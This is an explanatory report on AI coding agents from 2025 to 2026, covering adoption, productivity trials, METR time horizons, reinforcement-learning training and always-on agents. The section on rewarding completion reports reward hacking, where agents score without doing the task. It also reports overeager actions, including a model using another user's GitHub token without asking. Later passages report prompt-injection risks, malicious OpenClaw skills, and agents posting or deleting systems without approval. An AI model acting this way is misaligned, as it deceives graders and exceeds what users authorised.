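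In this smaller set, only 39.7% of pull requests drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2% received a formal review, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). Developers may have read some of the others without leaving a record. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, but Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. Codex produced about 65% of the set, and a developer who carefully checked its work before merging it may not have been counted. The count could also overstate human review, because some of the other accounts may belong to bots.

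Companies have responded to the shortage of reviewers by selling agents that review code. In July 2025 Cursor introduced Bugbot, which looks for bugs automatically and costs $40 a month per user, according to Oninvest. By October 2026, agents were increasingly reviewing code that other agents had written, according to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026). An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may share blind spots with the agent that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with autonomous systems. Anthropic also told them that it wanted to deploy millions of agents at once.

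### How often projects accept agents' work

Researchers usually count a pull request as accepted if someone merged it. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) uses this definition, counts closed requests as rejected, and leaves out those still open. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) filtered the smaller AIDev set and found an overall acceptance rate of 69.3%.

| Agent | Pull requests in the smaller set | Left after filtering | Accepted |
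|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 2,002 | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 569 | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 139 | 71.9% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 2,194 | 68.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 2,252 | 61.6% |

These rates are much higher than Devin's 15% success rate in Answer.AI's trial, but the tasks and tools were different, and the developers who opened these pull requests had presumably learned what to ask for. Some of the merged changes might also have needed a lot of correction.

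It would be a mistake to read the table as a ranking. Claude Code's rate rests on 139 pull requests, so the sampling error is about seven points either way, which covers Cursor, Copilot and Codex. The gap of 16 points between Codex and Devin is too large to be chance, but it has several possible explanations besides quality:

- The filtering removed more than 90% of Codex's pull requests and only about half of Devin's.
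- Only 8.3% of the projects received pull requests from more than one of the five agents, so the comparison is largely between different projects with different standards.
- A developer who dislikes what Codex wrote may never open a pull request. An agent that opens its own requests will have more of its failures on record.
- The data on Devin go back to December 2024, five months before the cloud version of Codex existed.

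AIDev is also a poor guide to how popular each agent was. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced the first version, in which Codex had opened 411,621 of 456,535 pull requests within about two months of its launch, and Claude Code only 1,509. By early 2026, Claude Code wrote roughly 4% of all commits (saved changes) on GitHub. Its use had grown greatly in between, but AIDev had probably also missed a lot of its work, because an agent on a programmer's own computer leaves fewer traces than a cloud service.

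### Whether agents save time

Merged pull requests don't show whether the programmer would have been faster without AI. Becker and Rush's team at METR tested this with a randomised trial in early 2025. They recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

The developers listed 246 real tasks, most of them up to two hours long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated

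S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

adjusting for how hard the developers expected each task to be. A value of −50% would mean that AI cut the time in half.

Developers in the trial took 19% longer with AI, or about 23 extra minutes on a two-hour task. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Such predictions can be unreliable, as with the stdlib bug, which its developer expected to take an hour to fix without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip ruled out AI, and the developer fixed the bug in 24 minutes.

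Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. They also warn against generalising, because the developers knew their projects very well and only 44% had used Cursor before. The trial is also limited as evidence about background agents, because it mostly tested people working with an assistant in an editor, and its short tasks gave them little opportunity to hand over a job and do something else.

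In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools, including Claude Code and Codex.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

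The later estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because the people who expected to gain most from AI did not take part. Some developers refused to join if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

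An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing tasks and developers. Using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, it estimated a speedup of about 20%. Programmers tend to report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and found that the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

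METR suspects that even these lower answers may be inflated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

The speed and value figures may differ because people use agents for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as a dashboard that takes minutes to build but doesn't matter much. Using agents in parallel also makes the speedup harder to measure. Some developers in the second experiment worked on something else while the agent ran, and then couldn't say how long the original task had taken. So neither experiment measured the ability to do several jobs at once, which is the benefit that sellers of background agents emphasise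 most. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and the current speedup is probably larger than either experiment found.

### Users and revenue

Sales grew far faster than the evidence that agents save time. The companies publish different measures, so it's hard to compare them directly.

| Product | Latest user count | Latest annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | Over 5 million a week, June 2026 | $1 billion, January 2026 |
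| Codex and ChatGPT Work combined | Over 40 million a week, October 2026 | – |
| Claude Code | – | Over $14 billion, June 2026 |
| Cursor | Over 1 million a day, April 2026 | $2.6 billion to over $4 billion, June 2026 |

Codex had fewer than 1 million weekly users in February 2026 and over 2 million by mid-March. OpenAI reported more than 5 million on 2 June, about 20% of them knowledge workers other than developers. In July it began counting Codex and ChatGPT Work users together. The Chinese news site Ifeng, in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), complained that OpenAI hadn't explained what made a user "active", or over what period. The combined count passed 40 million in October, according to Sina Tech's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). Much of this growth may have come from people who already used ChatGPT and had never written a program, because OpenAI had put both products inside the ChatGPT app.

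OpenAI also reports that 98% of its employees use Codex agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that all the figures in that report come from OpenAI.

Most public figures for Claude Code are for annualised revenue, which typically means a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. Drew's *How a Self-Taught Programmer Became the Father of Claude Code* puts it at $1 billion in December 2025. Anthropic's funding announcement in February 2026, which Willison (2026) quotes, gave over $2.5 billion and said that weekly users had doubled in six weeks. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) gives figures of above $6 billion at the end of March, $10 billion at the end of April and $14 billion in June.

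If those figures are right, Claude Code brought in very roughly $3.5 billion in the first half of 2026, or about a fifth of Anthropic's total revenue of $16.3 billion. Then growth slowed. The data company TickerTrends, which Huxiu cites, estimated that Claude Code grew 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August, while Codex grew 20.8%.

Techzine puts Cursor's annual revenue from business customers at about $2.6 billion, while Oninvest repeats a Forbes source's figure of more than $4 billion for total revenue. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, agreed in April to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or else pay $10 billion for joint work. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX would go ahead with the purchase.

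### How rivals answered each other

Cursor showed the clearest reaction to a rival. Like Apple, it depended on another company's model, but its supplier, Anthropic, started selling a competing product, Claude Code. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* says that Claude Code, together with the stronger Opus 4.5 model of November 2025, forced Cursor to declare a state of emergency and make training its own model a priority. This is fairly good evidence that competition changed why a company trained models. Cursor had some reason to do this anyway, since a company that pays for every token can save a lot of money with its own model. But it had grown for years without making this a priority, so the threat from Anthropic explains the urgency better than the cost does.

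Sacra also says that Claude Code prompted OpenAI to launch Codex. This is plausible for the command-line version, which came out 51 days after Claude Code and was similar in form. Hugging Face had shown in February 2025 that a capable team can build a harness in a day. The claim is less convincing for the cloud version, which came out 81 days after Claude Code. That version ran on a variant of o3 that OpenAI had trained for software engineering, and OpenAI had probably started the work before Claude Code existed.

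The evidence of pressure on OpenAI is stronger a year later. Reuters reported in April 2026 that competition from Claude Code had led the company to move resources into Codex and business tools. The report is credible because OpenAI was then well behind in a market it badly wanted.

GitHub launched Copilot's coding agent three days after the cloud version of Codex, far too soon to have copied it. Microsoft, GitHub's owner, was holding its annual developer conference that day and would have chosen the date long before. The two agents are similar mostly because programmers had used pull requests for years, and any company that wanted an agent to fit into their work would have chosen much the same design. The design had also been public since 2024, when Devin used it.

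The demand for managing several agents at once has a similar explanation. A user whose agent can work for half an hour without help will want to start another in the meantime. OpenAI's desktop app made this easier. Many observers saw the app as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic, but it could have been a response to user demand as well, because a feature that users want also helps win them from a rival.

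Cursor and Cognition both came to offer a code editor and agents that work alone. Cursor started with the editor, in which the programmer steers at every step, and later added agents, while Cognition started with an agent, Devin, and then bought an editor. This suggests that customers wanted both ways of working, and it's some evidence against the view that every company simply pushed for more autonomy. Cognition didn't give up on Devin, however. In September 2026 one of its engineers announced the factorisation of RSA-260, using software developed and run with Devin. RSA-260 was the largest number from a well-known set of cryptographic challenges that anyone had publicly factored.

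Customer behaviour also contributed to the move into office work. Anthropic built Cowork, an agent for general work, by extending what it had learned from Claude Code, and OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Work. *OpenAI pushes deeper into AI agents as Cursor joins intensifying enterprise race* (Chen, 2026) presents this as a contest between OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor. OpenAI had also noticed that knowledge workers were joining Codex more than three times as fast as developers, which would have been a good reason to build a product for them even without Cowork.

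Companies responded to each other fastest on usage limits, which they can change in hours. In July 2026, after releasing its GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI suspended the five-hour usage caps on its paid plans and reset users' allowances each time it passed another million users. Dong reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that within hours of OpenAI announcing it had reached 7 million users, Anthropic extended a discount on its Claude Fable 5 model and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. Anthropic may have had to decide about the discount around then anyway, but the higher limits are harder to explain without OpenAI's promotion.

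After OpenAI raised its usage limits, traffic reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours, and the company had trouble keeping the service running. The higher limits had little effect on what an agent could do without asking. They let each user run more agents for longer, but users had no more time to read the results.

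## Training for longer tasks, 2025 to 2026

Running an agent for longer only helps if it still works correctly after hundreds of steps. From 2025, developers trained models directly on long tasks and began to advertise how many hours an agent could work alone, though those hours were a poor measure of what the agents could do.

### Why long tasks are hard

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then 0.99^n, or about 37% for 100 steps.

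| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right instead of 99% makes a tenth as many mistakes, so it can attempt a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. Few people would notice the difference in a short chat.

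Real agents differ from this model because they can notice and repair mistakes. A coding agent that breaks a function will often see a test fail. If the agent in the example repaired nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 would do lasting damage. Its chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 90%, even though it made mistakes just as often. The ability to repair mistakes seems to be a large part of what improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can do mainly to greater reliability, a greater ability to adapt to mistakes, and better logical reasoning and tool use.

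*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps in models that answered directly. Qwen3 held up fairly well over 100 turns when it reasoned before answering. Telling a model to reconsider isn't a reliable remedy, since it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A failed test is more useful because it gives the model new information.

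### How developers train an agent by trial and error

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise this kind of recovery. For a coding agent, one round might go as follows:

1. The developer sets up an environment, here a sandbox with a repository that contains a bug, and gives the model its tools.
2. The model attempts the repair, choosing its own steps until it stops or runs out of time. It usually makes several separate attempts at the same task.
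3. An automatic grader runs tests that the model hasn't seen.
4. The grader gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
5. The training software updates the model's parameters so that the choices made in high-scoring attempts become more likely.

In one common method, the update depends on how each attempt's reward compares with the average for the group. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it, so the software reinforces the choices made in the successes and discourages those made in the failures.

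OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent in much the same way, according to members of its team in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. They put all the agent's tools on the same virtual machine, gave the model hard tasks that required them, and rewarded it for finishing "efficiently and correctly". The model learned when to use each tool without being told. For example, it learned to research restaurants in the text browser, then switch to the visual browser to look at the food and check for free tables. The team said it had used the same technique for o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model.

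This kind of training is inefficient on long tasks. If all eight attempts fail, every attempt scores the average and the model learns nothing, possibly after hours of computing. Researchers call rewards sparse when attempts rarely earn them. Even a successful attempt provides little information, because a single score covers hundreds of steps, and the update reinforces the wasteful steps along with the ones that solved the problem.

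Developers can reduce the problem by starting with tasks that the model sometimes completes, then making them longer as it improves. They can give partial credit, for example for each test that passes, though the model may then learn to collect the easy points and leave the job unfinished. They can also run more attempts at once. OpenAI's team used thousands of virtual machines, by one member's guess, and had to cope with websites that went down or couldn't handle the traffic. An attempt may also involve more text than a model can take in, so the team equipped ChatGPT agent with tools for documenting its work as it went.

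The model also needs variety in its training. OpenAI reported that Operator's model struggled with interfaces it had rarely encountered in training. On one task in an unfamiliar online text editor, it succeeded in four out of ten tries. A developer that wants an agent to work with accounting software therefore has good reason to build or buy an imitation of that software, with tasks and a grader. Supplying these environments became a business, and in September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Although this was only a discussion, it suggests how much a leading lab thought such training might be worth.

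This training depends on having a way to grade the results. Software can check a proof or run a program's tests, but it can't easily assess whether a new research direction was a good choice. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review.

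### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle comes from METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials of programmers' speed. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then gets six attempts at each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

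P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon might correspond to half an hour of running. The human time is that of a newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, and someone who knew the code well might need much less. A developer also can't reach a long horizon by stringing short jobs together. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because 1,000 people could do them at the same time.

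| Model | METR published an estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | About 55 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

METR changed its set of tasks twice in this period, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable, but the growth is far too large for these changes to explain.

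Growth also sped up. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for models released since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen to around 3.6 months by November.

Estimates of individual models' horizons are much less certain than the trend. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, blames a shortage of very long tasks and the model's ability to do most of the benchmark already. METR had also measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026),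 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore introduced longer and more open-ended tasks. Most of the human times for these tasks are also estimates, which is hard to avoid because timing several experts on a task that takes weeks would be slow and very expensive.

The trend surprised even specialists such as Cotra, who works at METR. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, about a working week.

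### What a long horizon leaves out

A 50% chance of success isn't good enough for most work, and horizons at 80% are much shorter. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considered a simple explanation for the gap: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. The 80% horizon would then be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fitted this well, with an 80% horizon of 20 minutes and a 50% horizon of 55 minutes.

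Random slips were probably no longer the main problem for the models of early 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR put the best public models' time horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success but only 1.5 hours for 80%. The error bars are wide, but across several recent models the 80% horizon was four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. In METR's tests of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This suggests that better per-step reliability would help with the mixed third, but that the model lacks something else on the tasks it always fails.

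Critics have also questioned the human completion times used to calculate the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3.

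Fithian (2026) raises a deeper objection in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both count as a tenfold gain. This makes the growth up to early 2025 look somewhat less impressive and the growth since then more impressive.

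The most practical criticism of METR's tasks is that they are too tidy. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check, and METR itself found that agents did worse on messier ones. Companies now have evidence from their own staff's use of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers the work its researchers give to agents, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports the main results. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

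Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading. At 80% success, Naam puts the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is a bit unfair to METR, which didn't measure those estimates, because Naam derived them from a general index of benchmark scores. The gap is still large when measured against the 1.5 hours that METR reported for the public models of early 2026, which is about six to ten times the real-work figures.

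Other tests on real work support Naam's view of the direction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5's came close. A year earlier, every model had clearly fallen short. Models are improving at work that needs judgment, then, but they remain much further from human experts at this work than at tasks that software can mark.

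### Seven hours, then thirty

In their marketing, developers preferred to cite how long a model could work. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that the Japanese company Rakuten had used the model for a large rewrite of open-source code that ran independently for seven hours. In September, OpenAI said that GPT-5-Codex could work for more than seven hours at a time, and two weeks later Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could stay focused for more than 30 hours.

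These claims are hard to reconcile with the measured horizons. If an agent works three times as fast as a person, seven hours of its work corresponds to about 21 hours of human work. The longest horizon METR had published by May 2025 was o3's, at about 110 minutes. Rakuten's job may have gone well, but by this estimate it was more than ten times as long as the tasks such models completed half the time. A company can publicize its best example without reporting how many other attempts failed.

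Running time is also a poor measure of ability, because a stuck agent may run longer than one that succeeds. Devin spent a day failing to set up applications for Answer.AI, much longer than Opus 4's run.

Agents worked for much shorter stretches in ordinary use than in the record runs. In October 2025, just after Anthropic advertised 30-hour runs, fewer than one in a thousand stretches of work in Claude Code lasted 25 minutes or more. Most users either didn't have jobs that needed 30 hours or didn't trust an agent with them.

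By the autumn of 2026, some of the publicity cited tokens and cost instead of hours of running time. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review based on early access, claimed that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single agent thread, and called it an AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour. Cost is a more useful figure for a buyer. The number of tokens has the same weakness as running time, since an agent can raise it by wasting tokens.

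### Rewarding completion can reward overstepping

A grader that checks only the final result gives the same score to an agent that fixed the bug properly and one that deleted a safety check to make the tests pass. It also gives no credit for stopping to ask. If an agent needs a password it hasn't received and stops to ask for it, the attempt scores 0. If it searches the computer, finds a colleague's password and finishes the job, the attempt scores 1, and training makes that behaviour more likely. A reward for efficiency could make this worse, because asking takes time.

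Two kinds of misbehaviour could result. In reward hacking, the agent gets a good score without doing the task. In an overeager action, it does the task but goes beyond what the user authorised.

According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Developers were training for this sort of task.

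The evidence on overeager actions is more anecdotal. Casey Chu, who worked on ChatGPT agent, said in the Sequoia interview that it was sometimes "a bit too overeager to complete your task". Chu's colleague Isa Fulford worried that an agent might buy a hundred versions of a product to make sure the user is satisfied. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its report on the model's tests and risks, describes a more troubling case from February 2026 or earlier. The model needed access to GitHub, found another user's access token, and used it without asking. This is very close to the imaginary password example, though the system card doesn't show that the reward caused the behavior.

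Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a broader version of the warning in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* reports that he worries training rewards models for high scores and not for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. One borrowed token is weak evidence for such a serious prediction, but it's the kind of behaviour his account would lead one to expect.

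Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic reported at launch that Opus 4, which it advertised for seven hours of independent work, was 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially prone to them. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before acting, which shows that developers can train for restraint as well as for completion. Incidents could also become more common even if the rate per task stayed the same or fell, because agents now have more access and run for longer.

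A convincing test would train the same model twice on the same tasks, penalising unauthorised steps in only one run, and compare the results. Without such a test, the most reasonable view is that rewarding completion pushes agents towards overstepping, and that developers can counteract this when they look for it and can recognise it. Overstepping will be harder to recognise in long tasks, where a single bad step may be hidden among hundreds of good ones.

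### Why developers trained for long tasks

Competition explains only part of the shift in training, and probably not the largest part. In METR's data, the length of tasks that models can complete has been growing since 2019, five years before Devin and well before companies had agents to sell.

The faster growth since 2023 is harder to attribute, because the commercial race and the new training methods arrived at about the same time. The methods did offer a real technical opportunity. OpenAI's team said it was surprised that the algorithm behind o1 also worked for deep research and then for operating a computer, and any lab with such a method would have wanted to see how far it went. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending and had less room to expand. The doubling time reported in November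 2026 shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

Reinforcement learning explains only part of the progress, however. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought that much larger training runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump.

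Developers also wanted to use such agents themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes the company's plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In it, the company says it had already met its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen. A company with these plans would have trained for long tasks even if no rival had sold an agent. OpenAI may be hurrying to automate research partly because Anthropic is trying to do the same, but that is a race to build better models more than a response to anyone's product.

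Customer demand probably mattered more for coding than for other work. Programmers were paying billions of dollars a year for coding agents by 2026, whereas most people who tried ChatGPT agent stopped using it.

Rivals' products had more influence on which long tasks developers trained for and how urgently. OpenAI moved resources into Codex in 2026 because of Claude Code, and this presumably affected its training as well as its software. Cursor is the clearest case, since it made training its own model a priority only after its supplier became a competitor. But Cursor adopted a method the large labs had already shown to work.

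## Agents that run all the time, 2026

In 2026 developers began selling agents that could find work for themselves by checking a user's email, calendar and other accounts between requests. Other agents could work for hours, but only after someone gave them a task. Unlike background coding agents, which work on a copy of a project, the new agents act in people's real accounts, where some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

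### Cowork and OpenClaw

Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a version of Claude Code for people who don't program. The user gives it access to a folder on their computer and describes a job, such as turning a pile of screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses, an example from Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Cowork ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the user's computer. At first it was available only on Macs and only to Max subscribers, who paid at least $100 a month. Pro subscribers, who paid at least $17 a month, got access four days later.

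OpenClaw had far fewer restrictions. The programmer Peter Steinberger had published it in November 2025 under another name. It is a free, open-source harness that users install on their own computer and connect to a model of their choice. They then send it instructions from an ordinary messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Suppose a user wants to know about any changes to a flight:

1. The user texts the request from a phone. The harness, running on a computer at home, adds it to a prompt along with notes it keeps about the user, and queries the model.
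2. The model calls for an edit to a checklist of standing jobs, and the harness saves it.
3. A timer, which OpenClaw calls a heartbeat, goes off every 30 minutes by default. The harness sends the checklist to the model, which looks up the flight.
4. If nothing has changed, the user hears nothing. If the flight is late, the agent sends a message, and it may also move a meeting if the user has given it access to the calendar.

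So the model in an "always-on" agent doesn't run all the time. It runs when a message or a timer starts the loop.

The two products helped each other. OpenClaw came out first, but excitement over Cowork brought it more users, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (March 2026). In September, however, the Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) still described agents like OpenClaw as popular with programmers but not widely used.

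OpenClaw's security problems came from the same design that made it useful. It can reach nearly everything its user can, unless the user has set up a sandbox, and it reads messages and web pages written by strangers. Axios described it as having "minimal guardrails". By contrast, an attacker who hijacks Cowork through a prompt injection should be confined to the folders and services the user has shared. Users also extend OpenClaw with "skills", packages of instructions and code that other people publish, and in early 2026 security researchers found malicious ones in its public directory.

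Despite these problems, OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026, and Altman said he would work on the next generation of personal agents. OpenClaw was to continue as an open-source project. The hire shows that OpenAI already wanted to build personal agents seven months before it released Dots.

### The rush after OpenClaw

By March, Axios was reporting that Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others were "fast-tracking" agents that businesses would find more acceptable than OpenClaw. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said every company needed an "OpenClaw strategy". Nvidia released NemoClaw, a set of services meant to make OpenClaw more reliable and secure. Perplexity presented its own agents as a more secure alternative and previewed one that runs on a Mac with access to local files.

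This is unusually good evidence that one product sped up the launch of others, because Nvidia and Perplexity named OpenClaw themselves. However, Huang had a commercial interest in promoting agents, since more agents mean more demand for Nvidia's chips. Axios doesn't give the companies' original launch dates, so it's hard to tell whether "fast-tracking" saved them days or months.

Anthropic's response is harder to judge. In under a month it added three features to Cowork:

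- scheduled tasks, on 25 February
- Dispatch, a continuous conversation through which the user can direct Cowork from a phone, on 17 March
- control of the user's screen, mouse and keyboard, on 23 March

CIO Dive described the last of these as one of a series of launches that followed OpenClaw. *How Anthropic is turning Claude into an ‘always-on’ agent* (Sawers, 2026) also discussed the March features in the context of OpenClaw's success. Axios quoted an entrepreneur who called Dispatch "OpenClaw for grown-ups".

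Anthropic had been selling computer use to developers since October 2024, and its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, had offered scheduled tasks since November 2025, before most people had heard of OpenClaw. The newest feature was Dispatch, which let Cowork users do something close to texting their computer. OpenClaw probably influenced the form of these features and how quickly Anthropic released them more than what Claude could do. According to Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer*, Claude was supposed to ask permission before operating the computer, and Anthropic still advised against using the feature with sensitive information.

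In the same article, Axios described two incidents that show the risk of giving agents wide access, even at technology companies. At Meta, an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information. Meta said it had no evidence that any employee had looked at the data. At Amazon Web Services, an agent deleted and recreated a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A person had set the agent's permissions wrongly.

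A permission prompt might have stopped the forum post, but the damage occurred because a person trusted what the agent wrote. Approving each action gives little protection if people treat the agent's output as expert advice.

### From the user's computer to the cloud

An agent running on a laptop stops when the user closes the lid. The large developers therefore moved these agents to their own servers, which also gave the developers more control over what the agents could access.

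OpenAI's workspace agents, which Ubergizmo (2026) covered in April, were an early example of agents that run all the time. They were for organisations, ran in the cloud, kept working while users were offline, and could take requests through Slack. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, by default a person had to approve any action that changed something, although whoever set up the agent could change this requirement. In June Anthropic released Claude Tag, which joins a company's Slack channels. Quartz (2026) reported that employees can assign it tasks, but that it also monitors the channels and acts on its own.

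On 7 July Anthropic began moving Cowork to the cloud, so that scheduled tasks could run while all of the user's devices were off. Two days later OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work (MacRumors, *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models*, 2026). Two days was too short for either company to have built its product in response to the other's, but each may have timed its launch with the other in mind.

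ChatGPT Work also lets an outside event start a task. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists new Gmail messages, new posts in a Slack channel and activity on a GitHub pull request as triggers. An event trigger responds faster than a timer, but it also lets a stranger start the agent by sending an email. The user chooses the task in advance but doesn't choose the text that the agent will read while doing it.

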